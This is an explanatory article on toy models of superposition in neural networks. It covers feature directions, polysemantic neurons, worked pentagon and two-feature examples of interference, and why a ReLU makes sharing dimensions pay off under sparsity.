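# Toy models of superposition: how many features share few dimensions, and what interference costs

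## Features, directions and polysemantic neurons

In the study of neural networks, superposition means that a layer represents more features of its input than it has dimensions. The toy model of superposition is a very small network in which researchers can observe this. Its input is a list of features, most of them zero at any one time. The network maps the list to a layer with fewer dimensions than there are features, then reconstructs the list as well as it can. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built the model in *Toy Models of Superposition* to explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. This is a long-standing obstacle to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by looking inside it.

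### Activations as vectors, features as directions

Each neuron in a layer outputs one number, its activation. A layer of m neurons therefore turns an input into a vector of m numbers, or a point in m-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in French.

That definition is loose, but nobody has a much better one. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, any property that a human can understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They wrote with the third in mind, though they admitted that it is slightly circular. The toy model avoids this difficulty because the experimenter makes up the features, and each one is an entry in the input vector.

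Suppose now that every feature has a direction, a fixed vector W_i in the layer's space. When several features are active with values x_1, x_2 and so on, the layer's activation vector h is the sum of their directions, each scaled by its value:

h = x_1 W_1 + x_2 W_2 + … + x_n W_n

The simplest way to read feature i back out is to take the dot product of h with W_i, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If all directions have length 1 and are orthogonal (at right angles to one another), this returns exactly x_i.

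If the directions of two features aren't at right angles, activity in one feature changes the value read for the other. This error is called interference. Suppose two features in two dimensions have directions W_1 = (1, 0) and W_2 = (0.6, 0.8), which both have length 1 and have a dot product of 0.6. If feature 2 is active with value 1 and feature 1 is absent, then h = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of h with W_2 is 1, which is correct, but its dot product with W_1 is 0.6 when it should be 0. If both features are active with value 1, then h = (1.6, 0.8) and both dot products are 1.6 instead of 1.

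With only two features, a better readout removes the interference. The vector (1, −0.75) has a dot product of 1 with W_1 and 0 with W_2, so it recovers feature 1 exactly. This stops working once there are more features than dimensions. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. It places red, green and blue 120 degrees apart in a plane, at (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). The three directions add up to zero, so adding equal amounts of all three colours does not change the resulting point. No readout of any kind can distinguish a dark red with one third red and no green or blue from a salmon pink with full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue, because both land on (1/3, 0).

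If at most two of the three colours are ever present together, each point in the plane corresponds to a single colour again. This excludes colours that mix all three, such as white and salmon. The condition is a simple case of sparsity, the assumption that most features are absent most of the time. It's a plausible assumption about the world. Most patches of an image, for example, contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

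### The linear representation hypothesis

All of this assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks represent features as directions. Elhage and colleagues split the hypothesis into the claim that activations decompose into features that one can understand independently of each other, and the claim that each feature corresponds to a direction. The hypothesis treats only the step from feature values to activations as linear. The network almost certainly uses nonlinear steps to compute the value of a feature such as "dog's head" from pixels or words.

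The best-known evidence that features correspond to directions comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language-processing systems use to represent words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives something close to the vector for "queen", which suggests that there is a direction for gender. The architecture of neural networks is another reason to expect features to be directions. A typical layer takes weighted sums of the previous layer's activations and then applies a simple nonlinear function, so a neuron in the next layer needs only one weighted sum to pick out a feature that lies along a direction. Extracting a feature stored in a more complex form would take several layers.

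The phrase "linear representation hypothesis" appeared in two new papers in 2022 and 447 in 2025, but Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) find in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that researchers mean different things by it. In the strong version, all features are linear directions, but there are counterexamples. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and one type of recurrent network uses concentric layers to encode the position of a token (a word or piece of a word). In the weak version, some features are linear directions. Plenty of evidence supports this version, though it is hard to see what finding would refute it.

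Results also depend on which feature researchers look for. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear readouts fitted to its activations distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but readouts fitted to distinguish "my" stones from "your" stones reached 99%. The network did represent the board linearly, but in terms the researchers had not tried first. The toy model avoids these problems because its linear map is built in, so its results apply to real networks only where something like the hypothesis holds.

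### Neurons and privileged bases

If features are directions, the layer determines whether there is any reason to expect each feature to line up with a single neuron.

A word embedding has no privileged basis, meaning that no set of axes is special. If we multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix M and the weights that read the embeddings by its inverse, the two changes cancel and the network computes the same output, but every coordinate of the embedding now means something different. There is therefore no more reason to examine coordinate 17 than any other direction.

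A nonlinearity applied to each coordinate separately, such as the ReLU, breaks this symmetry. The ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so it maps (1, −1) to (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). Because the result depends on the axes, a layer like this has a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues reserve the word "neuron" for its axes. A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will.

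### Room for more directions than dimensions

An m-dimensional space holds at most m mutually orthogonal directions. If a weighted sum of vectors along these directions is zero, taking its dot product with any one of the vectors shows that that vector's weight is zero. So none of the vectors is a combination of the others, and an m-dimensional space can hold at most m such vectors.

A high-dimensional space can hold far more directions if they only have to be nearly orthogonal. In a plane, three directions can get no closer to orthogonal than in the colour example, where every pair has a dot product of −1/2. But in m dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 is a sum of m small positive and negative terms that mostly cancel. Its typical size is about 1/√m, or 0.1 in a hundred dimensions and 0.01 in ten thousand. If overlaps up to some small fixed size are allowed, the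 number of directions that fit grows exponentially with m.

According to the superposition hypothesis, trained networks use nearly orthogonal directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. Each active feature then interferes slightly with the readings of many others. Sparsity reduces this interference because inactive features cause none, and a nonlinear function such as the ReLU can filter out some of the small interference that remains.

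### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A polysemantic neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated features. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They generated images that excite the neuron to check whether cats and cars might share some subtle visual property. The images contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with nothing evident in common. Brains have similar neurons. The "Jennifer Aniston neuron" that neuroscientists once reported also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

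Polysemanticity is an observable property of neurons. Superposition is a claim about how many feature directions a layer holds, and it is one possible explanation for polysemanticity. People often confuse the two, partly because superposition implies polysemanticity, but not the reverse. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must help represent more than one feature.

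Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, as an example with two features in two dimensions shows. If each feature has its own neuron, the feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both directions by 45 degrees, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) does, gives roughly (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each neuron now responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic, but the directions are still orthogonal. When both features are active at value 1, h is (0, 1.41) and its dot product with either direction is exactly 1, so the features don't interfere.

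This can happen even with a ReLU, which forbids negative activations. Two directions without negative entries can be orthogonal only if they share no neuron, but a linear readout can recover features whose directions aren't orthogonal. In the leaky pair from earlier, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the first neuron responds to both features, and a linear readout still recovers both exactly. Definitions differ slightly on whether this pair is in superposition. Shi and colleagues' definition would include it, because they count features as being in superposition whenever their directions overlap and some decoder can recover them. Elhage and colleagues' definition would not, because they compare the number of features with the number of dimensions, and this pair has two of each.

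Neurons can also be polysemantic because a computation uses mixtures of its inputs. The product of two numbers x and y equals a quarter of (x + y)² − (x − y)², so a network that multiplies might well have neurons that respond to x + y and to x − y. Someone who varied x and y one at a time would find that every neuron responds to both and might call the neurons polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions.

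If the features are merely rotated away from the neuron axes, a change of axes can give each feature its own coordinate. Under superposition, no change of axes can do this, because there are more features than dimensions. Researchers then have to look for more directions than there are dimensions, usually with dictionary learning, which describes each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, points out that dictionary learning can recover interpretable features even without superposition, so its success does not show which case applies.

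### From word senses to a toy network

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) traces the modern notion of superposition to two pieces of work on embeddings. One is *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2016). The word "tie" can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match, but it has only one embedding. Arora, Li and colleagues argued that this embedding is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors the separate senses would have had, each weighted by its share of the word's occurrences.

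To test this, they made artificial ambiguous words by picking pairs of words and replacing every occurrence of either one in Wikipedia with a single invented token. They then compared the token's embedding with the predicted sum. For GloVe embeddings, the cosine similarity (1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for orthogonal ones) was 0.91 with a thousand pairs and 0.77 with thirty thousand. They also recovered senses of real words by describing every embedding as a combination of a few vectors from a shared set of about 2,000, which they called atoms of discourse.

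Goh (2016), in *Decoding The Thought Vector*, applied the idea to deeper networks, a face generator and an image captioner. Both pass their data through a narrow middle layer, and Goh conjectured that the vector there is a sparse sum of meaningful directions, like a set of tags. For faces, dictionary learning found directions for lighting, sunglasses and facial hair. In one captioning example, the photograph showed keyboards and Lego figures, but the caption mentioned only computer equipment. The vector still contained a component that Goh labelled "skateboarder", which was apparently how the network represented the figures. These results are suggestive, but dictionary learning fits sparse sums to any data, whether or not the data have that structure. Goh left open whether sparse coding was the true description or only an approximation.

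Olah and colleagues arrived at the idea of superposition by studying individual neurons in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects cars by responding to windows above and wheels below. In the next layer, the car feature is spread across several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Because the network had already separated cars from dogs, they took the later mixing as a sign that it was useful, rather than a failure to tell the two apart. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, a later layer can still determine which was present, and the network needs one fewer neuron. They called this superposition. Nobody had a full list of InceptionV1's features, so nobody could compare their number with the number of neurons.

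Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves, so they knew exactly which features went in and could read each one's direction from the trained weights. In their introductory example, a network has to pass five features of differing importance through two dimensions. When the features are always active, the trained network keeps the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is zero 80% of the time, it keeps four, in two pairs whose members point in opposite directions. At 90%, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon.

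## The model: squeezing many features through few dimensions

The network that arranges five features in a pentagon has 15 adjustable numbers: two coordinates for each feature's direction and one bias for each output. This is few enough to follow an input through the network by hand. The larger versions in the basic experiments, with 20 or 80 features, work the same way.

### The inputs

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Each number is independently zero with probability S and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Elhage and colleagues usually gave all features in a network the same S, so each is active with probability p = 1 − S. They pictured the list as the activations of a much larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. The toy model tests whether a narrower layer can hold those activations well enough for the next layer to recover them.

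With five features and p = 0.05, about 77% of inputs are entirely zero. Roe and Goldstein point out in *Alternative Models of Superposition* that about 20% have one active feature and only 2% have more than one. Nine out of ten non-zero inputs therefore have a single active feature, with no others to interfere with it. This proportion depends on the number of features, n, as well as on p. With 80 features and the same p, inputs have four active features on average.

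The uniform distribution between 0 and 1 is arbitrary, and Elhage and colleagues thought an exponential or power-law distribution would have been just as natural. Treating features as independent is also a simplification, since whiskers and fur often appear in the same images.

### The projection and the readout

The network first computes the hidden layer,

h = Wx

where W is a table of weights with m rows and n columns. Column i is the feature direction W_i, so this is the same sum of scaled directions as before, with the linear representation hypothesis built in. The network then computes the output,

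x' = ReLU(W^T h + b)

where W^T is W with its rows and columns swapped, and b is a list of n biases. Multiplying h by W^T takes the dot product of h with every feature direction, which is the simple readout from the previous section. The network then adds each output's bias and applies the ReLU.

A more ordinary network would have separate weights for the second step. Elhage and colleagues reused W so that the network writes and reads each feature along the same direction, which leaves no doubt about which direction belongs to the feature. This readout is exact for orthogonal directions of length 1, so it should be nearly right for nearly orthogonal ones.

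Reusing W for the readout can increase the error. Suppose five features vary equally and independently around zero, their directions have length 1 and form a pentagon, and the readout is linear. A result from Shi and colleagues then implies that the squared error with W^T is 5/2 times that of the best separately fitted readout. In this linear case, the network could avoid the extra error by shortening the directions, so reusing W is less restrictive than that ratio suggests.

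The hidden layer has no bias and no activation function, which is unusual. A blog post, *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition*, explains why. With a nonlinearity there, W^T would no longer be an obvious choice of readout, and the dot products between feature directions would no longer show how features interfere. It also means that the hidden layer has no privileged basis. (A later section covers the variant with a ReLU in the hidden layer.)

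A positive bias lets the network always output the average value, p/2, for a feature it doesn't represent, which is the best it can do for that feature. For features it does represent, a negative bias pushes small amounts of interference below zero, where the ReLU removes them. Elhage and colleagues included the ReLU because real networks apply an activation function when they compute with features, and whether superposition appears at all turns out to depend on the ReLU.

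### The loss

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error between input and output, weighted by importance:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

I_i is the importance of feature i, which represents how much that feature helps with a task. For example, a network that has to tell dog breeds apart gains a lot from detecting floppy ears and very little from detecting most other things.

The loss sums the error over all features, including absent ones, so reading 0.3 for an absent feature adds as much to the loss as a 0.3 error on a present one. Roe and Goldstein tested how much this matters. They removed the ReLU, put 100 features through two dimensions, and counted only the error on one target feature per input. When they switched on one feature at a time, the correct output was the highest for 31 of the 100. So a network without a ReLU can store many features in two dimensions if the loss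 ignores false readings. They worked on this for about 30 hours and were not confident in it, and several readers objected that ignoring the absent features makes the task unrealistically easy. I think the objection is fair for the toy model, because a network that gives dozens of false readings has not recovered its input.

### A pentagon, worked through

We number the five features in order around the pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, and all other pairs are 144° apart. The cosines of these angles are 0.309 and −0.809, so the overlap is positive between neighbours and negative, with a larger magnitude, between non-neighbours.

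Suppose that all directions have the same squared length a, and all outputs have the same bias b. When one feature is active with value 1, its own output should be 1, and its neighbours' outputs should be 0:

a + b = 1

0.309a + b = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 0.691a = 1. So a = 1.447 and b = −0.447, and each direction has length 1.203. The directions are longer than 1 to make up for what the bias takes away. (Elhage and colleagues print the length as 1/(1 − b), but the first equation requires the squared length to be 1 − b.)

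The dot product is then 1.447 for a direction with itself, 0.447 for neighbours and −1.171 for non-neighbours. To find an output, we multiply each active feature's value by the relevant dot product, add the results, subtract 0.447 and replace the total with zero if it is negative.

| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at value 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
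| 1, at value 0.5 | 0.276 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2, both at 1 | 1.447 | 1.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3, both at 1 | 0 | 0.447 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When a single feature is at full strength, the model reproduces it exactly. At half strength, the output is 0.5 × 1.447 − 0.447, or about 0.28, because the bias subtracts the same amount however weak the feature is. Any value below 0.309 gives an output of zero.

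Two neighbours reinforce each other. Each output is 1.447 + 0.447 − 0.447 = 1.447, so the model recovers the right two features but makes both too strong.

When two non-neighbours, such as features 1 and 3, are both active at 1, they cancel. With the bias of −0.447, the sum for each is 1.447 − 1.171 − 0.447 = −0.171, which the ReLU turns into zero. Feature 2, which lies between them and is inactive, receives 0.447 from each and ends up at 0.447 after the bias. The squared error is 1 + 1 + 0.2 = 2.2, which is worse than the 2 that the network would get by outputting all zeros. A better readout couldn't reliably fix this, because W_1 + W_3 is exactly 0.618 times W_2, so the hidden layer is in the same state as when feature 2 is active alone at 0.618.

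These weights are convenient for arithmetic, but training on values between 0 and 1 leads to slightly different ones because it minimises the average error over the whole range. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, calculated the best pentagon for inputs with exactly one active feature. Its squared length is 1.370 and its bias is −0.282. When a feature is at 1, the model outputs 1.09 for it and 0.14 for each of its neighbours, which should be 0. When a feature is at 0.5, the model outputs 0.40 for it, compared with 0.28 using the weights in the table. By their formula for the loss, the average squared error is 0.016, half the 0.032 of the table's weights, because the improvement for weak features outweighs the small interference from strong ones.

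### Reading the trained weights

In two dimensions, one can draw the feature directions. For larger networks, Elhage and colleagues looked at the overlap matrix W^T W, whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of W_i and W_j. Because the output equals ReLU(W^T W x + b), this entry is also the weight from input j to output i. Diagonal entries measure how strongly each feature passes through to its own output, and off-diagonal entries measure interference. In the pentagon, every row contains 1.447 once, 0.447 twice and −1.171 twice. Rotating all the directions together changes W but not the overlap matrix, which is useful because the hidden layer has no special axes.

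In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) reinterpreted the model as a simple circuit, rather than a store for features. The circuit should copy each input to its own output, but it is squeezed into too few dimensions. The off-diagonal entries of the input-to-output weight matrix are then unwanted connections. The researchers trained two networks from different random starting points, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions, and stopped before training had fully converged. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other.

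The length of W_i shows whether the network represents feature i. It is about 1 for a represented feature and about 0 for one that the network has dropped, although the pentagon shows that it can exceed 1. To see whether a feature shares its direction with others, Elhage and colleagues added up the squared overlaps,

Σ_{j≠i} (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. The sum is 0 if feature i is orthogonal to all the others and 1 if it belongs to an antipodal pair of unit length. In the pentagon with squared length 1.447 it is 2.17, and 87% of that comes from the two non-neighbours.

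Feature dimensionality combines the two measurements:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

The sum in the denominator now includes feature i itself. A feature orthogonal to all the others has D_i = 1, and each member of an antipodal pair has D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. Each feature in the pentagon has D_i = 1.447/(1.447 + 2.17) = 2/5, so the five together use exactly the two dimensions available. Elhage and colleagues noticed in their experiments that the dimensionalities add up to m when the features are packed efficiently. Shi and colleagues point out that this quantity is identical to what other researchers call feature capacity, whose total has been proven never to exceed m.

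Dimensionality doesn't measure how strongly a feature is represented. Each feature in a pentagon has dimensionality 2/5 whatever the pentagon's size, and a feature with a very short vector has dimensionality 1 if that vector is orthogonal to all the others. Dimensionality therefore has to be read together with the vector's length.

The rescaling in the denominator also matters. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) repeated the experiments with a formula that omits it. For 160 features in 20 dimensions, with every feature always active, the results give all 160 a dimension to themselves, which is impossible if the total is at most 20. When each feature was zero 99% of the time, Bal found a dimensionality of about 0.08 and a squared length of about 1.40, and called this a third regime, in which every feature overlaps slightly with very many others. With the rescaling,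 0.08 becomes about 0.11. That is close to 1/8, the share each feature would get if 160 features divided 20 dimensions equally, so the low number reflects crowding and doesn't mean that the network dropped the features.

### What the networks learn as features become sparser

In their first full experiment, Elhage and colleagues used 20 features and five dimensions, and gave feature i an importance of I_i = 0.7^i. Each feature is 0.7 times as important as the one before it, so the last has about a thousandth of the importance of the first, and the top five account for 83% of the total. They trained networks at several levels of sparsity, from features that are always active to features active once in a thousand inputs. For comparison, they trained a linear model, the same network without the ReLU.

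The linear model represents the five most important features, each with its own dimension, and drops the other fifteen. If training goes well, the model learns this solution at every level of sparsity. The overlap matrix then has ones in the first five diagonal entries and zeros everywhere else. The biases are zero for the five represented features, and each of the other biases equals its feature's average value.

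The ReLU model learns the same solution when features are always active. As they become sparser, it begins to represent more than five features. The less important features share dimensions first, in antipodal pairs, while the most important keep dimensions of their own. That order makes sense because the loss gives less weight to errors on less important features. With still sparser features, the most important ones share dimensions too, and more crowded arrangements replace the pairs. Some overlaps are now positive, as between neighbours in the pentagon, and the biases become negative to suppress them.

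A larger network with 80 features, 20 dimensions and importance 0.9^i behaved much like the smaller one, and Elhage and colleagues described the result as essentially a rescaled version. One can't compare networks by their loss across levels of sparsity, because sparser inputs change the task.

When features differ in importance, the network can drop the least important first, but it can also drop some when all are equally important. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies the equal-importance case. It distinguishes partial representation, where the network represents more features than it has dimensions but still drops some, from full representation, where it keeps them all. In the five-feature example from the previous section, the two antipodal pairs are a partial representation and the pentagon is a full one.

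Very sparse features also make it easy to stop training too early. Bal trained networks with 20 features and 20 dimensions, so superposition was unnecessary. When each feature was zero 99% of the time, 82% of features appeared to share dimensions after 1,500 training steps. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension and the loss was close to zero. A rare feature appears in few training examples, so the network takes longer to separate it from the others. With two-dimensional hidden layers, training often settles on an arrangement that isn't the best one. For their work on pentagons, Elhage and colleagues trained each network several times and kept the one with the lowest loss.

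### Replications

Several researchers outside the original team reproduced results from an early draft using their own code, and Elhage and colleagues published the researchers' comments alongside the paper. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI obtained similar plots for the basic experiments, feature dimensionality and the sudden drops in loss during training, "with very little fuss". Spencer Becker-Kahn, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, replicated some of the main graphs. Marius Hobbhahn, a doctoral student in Tübingen, repeated the basic experiments and those with a nonlinear hidden layer, with the same results. These replications make it very unlikely that the results come from a bug, but they all used the toy model rather than a real network.

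Tom McGrath at DeepMind calculated the exact expected loss for two features in one dimension, without biases. He found a solution that the original paper had missed, in which both features point the same way with a length of about 0.71. This can be the best solution when the features are important and not very sparse. Both outputs then equal the average of the two features, so they no longer distinguish one feature from the other. Kshitij Sachan at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the basic experiments and the diagrams that show when a feature is dropped, shares a dimension or gets its own. When the Redwood group replaced the ReLU with other activation functions, those diagrams looked quite different, and some functions led to more polysemanticity than others.

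## Why a ReLU makes sharing dimensions worthwhile

The linear model and the ReLU model minimise the same squared error, but only the ReLU model represents more features than it has dimensions. An overlap between two feature directions must therefore cause a different amount of error in each model.

### The linear model gains nothing from overlap

In the linear model, output j adds up every feature x_i multiplied by the dot product W_i · W_j, then adds a bias. Suppose for now that the features vary independently around zero with variance 1, so that the biases can be zero. Output j then has two sources of error. Feature j itself arrives multiplied by ‖W_j‖², which may not be 1, and every other feature i leaks in with strength W_i · W_j. When we square the error and take the average, the products of different features cancel out, which leaves

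L = Σ_i I_i (1 − ‖W_i‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_i · W_j)²

Elhage and colleagues call the first sum "feature benefit", because it shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second "interference". Interference depends on the square of the overlap, so an overlap of −0.5 adds as much interference as one of 0.5.

They adapted this formula from *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013), which studied linear networks with separate input and output weights. There, too, one part of the error falls as the network learns each pattern in the data, and another part pushes the weights for different patterns towards right angles. If the hidden layer has m units, training can settle only where the network has learned the m strongest patterns. Every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle, where some small change to the weights lowers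 the error.

The toy model's features are never negative, so their average isn't zero, but the biases can compensate for this. The loss is then proportional to each feature's variance, p/3 − p²/4, so changing p rescales the loss without changing which weights are best. The linear model therefore learns the same solution at every level of sparsity.

To see why overlap never helps, take features of equal importance. The loss is then the sum of the squared entries of the identity matrix minus the overlap matrix W^T W, which equals Σ(1 − λ)², where the λ are the n eigenvalues of W^T W (the factors by which it stretches its eigenvectors). W has only m rows, so at most m of these eigenvalues are nonzero. Each of the other n − m adds 1 to the loss, so the loss can't fall below n − m. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) gives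 essentially this argument. A network can reach n − m without any overlap by keeping m features at right angles and dropping the rest.

Overlap can match this loss, though. Three directions 120° apart in a plane, each with squared length 2/3, have dot products of −1/3 with one another. Feature benefit contributes 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 and interference contributes 6 × (1/3)² = 2/3, for a total of 1, the same as dropping one feature. When the features differ in importance, the lowest possible loss is the combined importance of the n − m least important features, and the network reaches it only by giving each of the others its own dimension. For example, with two features of importance 1 and I in one dimension, the best antipodal pair of equal lengths has a loss of (1 + I)/2, while dropping the second feature has a loss of I, which is lower whenever I is below 1. Principal component analysis, a standard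 method that compresses data by keeping only the directions along which they vary most, behaves the same way.

In a forum post, Linda describes running into the tie while training linear networks to pass three, four or five equally important features through two dimensions, mostly with exactly one feature active. With squared error, the directions showed no consistent pattern from one run to the next. With the fourth power of the error, they spread out. With three features, the best triangle makes three errors of 1/3 whichever feature is active, whereas dropping a feature makes one error of 1 on a third of inputs. The total squared error averages 1/3 either way, but the total fourth power averages 1/27 for the triangle and 1/3 for dropping. Linda concludes that squared error is unsuitable for toy models of superposition. That seems too broad, because the problem is squared error combined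 with a linear readout. Elhage and colleagues got superposition with squared error once they added a ReLU.

### Sorting inputs by the number of active features

With a ReLU, the average loss no longer reduces to a short formula. Elhage and colleagues instead sort the inputs by how many features are active:

L = (1 − p)^n L_0 + p(1 − p)^(n−1) L_1 + p²(1 − p)^(n−2) L_2 + … + p^n L_n

Here L_k is the error added up over every possible set of k active features and averaged over their values. When no feature is active, each output is just ReLU(b_i), so L_0 = Σ_i I_i ReLU(b_i)², which penalises positive biases and nothing else. The next term, L_1, is where superposition becomes attractive. For a feature active at value 1, it has the form

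Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_i · W_j + b_j)²

This is the linear formula with a ReLU around each output. When only feature i is active and the bias is zero, a negative W_i · W_j pushes output j below zero. The ReLU then returns 0, which is correct because feature j is absent, so negative interference causes no error. For the three colours 120° apart, with directions of length 1, a linear readout of pure red at full strength gives −1/2 for green and for blue. A ReLU turns both into zero, so the network recovers any single colour exactly, at any strength.

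When two features are active, the same overlap causes errors, as it did for non-neighbours in the pentagon. If red and green are both at full strength, each comes out at 1/2.

These later terms matter more in larger networks, where several features are often active at once. But only features whose directions overlap can interfere. If a network consists of antipodal pairs at right angles to one another, its loss is the sum of the pairs' losses, and an input causes an error only if it activates both members of a pair. Elhage and colleagues note that in trained networks in general, each feature tends to overlap with only a few others, so interference builds up less often than the total number of active features would suggest.

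There is a limit to how many directions can avoid positive overlaps. In m dimensions it is 2m, and m antipodal pairs reach it. This fits the experiment with 20 features, where pairs appeared before more crowded arrangements. (With lengths fixed at 1 and biases at zero, minimising the interference term becomes a generalised Thomson problem, which asks how to spread mutually repelling points over a sphere.)

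### What a negative bias costs

In the pentagon, a negative bias removed the interference between neighbours but also weakened the features that were present. Shi and colleagues point out the same trade-off.

We can calculate the error from sharing dimensions when exactly one feature is active. Suppose all directions have the same length, and the cosine of the angle between a feature and its nearest neighbours is c, with c above zero. To get an output of 1 for a feature at full strength and 0 for its neighbours, we need a squared length of 1/(1 − c) and a bias of −c/(1 − c). A feature with value x then produces the output (x − c)/(1 − c), or zero if x is below c. The squared error, averaged over values of x between 0 and 1, is c²/3.

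If the network instead uses directions of length 1 and no bias, it reproduces the active feature exactly but outputs cx instead of zero for each neighbour, which adds an average squared error of c²/3 per neighbour. The bias replaces these errors with a single error of the same size on the active feature, so it lowers the total when there are two or more neighbours. In a pentagon, c is 0.309 and each feature has two neighbours, so the bias lowers the average squared error from 0.064 to the 0.032 given earlier. For comparison, a network that drops a feature and outputs zero for it has an average squared error of 0.333 when that feature is active.

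### Two features in one dimension

The smallest network with more features than dimensions has two features and one dimension. Let the features have importance 1 and I. Each is active with probability p, independently of the other, and takes a value between 0 and 1 when active.

If the network stores two features as an antipodal pair, with W = (1, −1) and no biases, the hidden layer holds x_1 − x_2. The outputs are ReLU(x_1 − x_2) and ReLU(x_2 − x_1). When only one feature is active, both outputs are exactly right. When the features have values 0.8 and 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3. In general, each output is wrong by the smaller of the two values.

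The probability that the smaller of two such values exceeds t is (1 − t)², so its density is 2(1 − t). Its average square is the integral of 2t²(1 − t) from 0 to 1, which is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. Both features are active with probability p², so

cost of sharing = (1 + I) p²/6

If the network drops the second feature, it can represent the first one exactly, with W = (1, 0). For the second, it outputs the average value, p/2, so the expected squared error is the feature's variance. The average of x² is 1/3 for an active feature and therefore p/3 overall. Subtracting the square of the average gives

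cost of dropping = I (p/3 − p²/4)

*Emergent phases of superposition* gives a general formula for an unrepresented feature, which reduces to this one when the feature's values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

When the features are equally important, sharing is better than dropping one if p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, which simplifies to p < 4/7, or about 0.57. For other values of I, sharing is better than dropping the less important feature when I is between 2p/(4 − 5p) and (4 − 5p)/(2p).

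| p | Cost of sharing, I = 1 | Cost of dropping, I = 1 | Values of I for which sharing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 | none |
| 0.8 | 0.213 | 0.107 | none |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 | none (tie at I = 1) |
| 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.67 to 1.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.030 | 0.078 | 0.24 to 4.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.0033 | 0.031 | 0.057 to 17.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.000033 | 0.0033 | 0.005 to 198 |

Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature is active, so for rare features the average error is roughly proportional to p, the probability that a feature is active. Sharing a dimension causes an error only when both features are active, so the average error is proportional to p². Dropping a feature therefore causes about nine times as much error as sharing when features are active one time in ten, and about a hundred times as much when they are active one time in a hundred.

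The exact threshold of 4/7 depends on the details. If we let the vectors in the antipodal pair lengthen, their best squared length near the threshold is about 1.13, and the threshold moves to p = 0.58. The network's output for a dropped feature matters more. If it outputs zero instead of the average, dropping gives a loss of p/3, and at equal importance sharing is better for every p below 1. Shi and colleagues work through a version in which features are either 0 or 1. Sharing then gives a loss of 2p² and dropping with an output of zero gives a loss of p, so the threshold is 1/2. If the network outputs the average instead, dropping gives a loss of p(1 − p) and the threshold falls to 1/3.

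Shi and colleagues also use this version to isolate what the ReLU contributes. Given only x_1 − x_2, the best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The ReLU readout improves as features become rarer, leaving p/(1 − p) of the variance unexplained, which is about 11% at p = 0.1 and 1% at p = 0.01. A researcher who tests a layer with a linear readout can therefore get a poor score for a feature that the layer does store.

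### Phase diagrams

Elhage and colleagues mapped the outcomes for two features in one dimension by varying the importance of the second, extra feature from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. At each point they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They coloured the point by whether the extra feature was missing, shared the dimension or occupied it alone. Physicists call this kind of map a phase diagram, after the ones that show the temperatures and pressures at which water is ice, liquid or steam.

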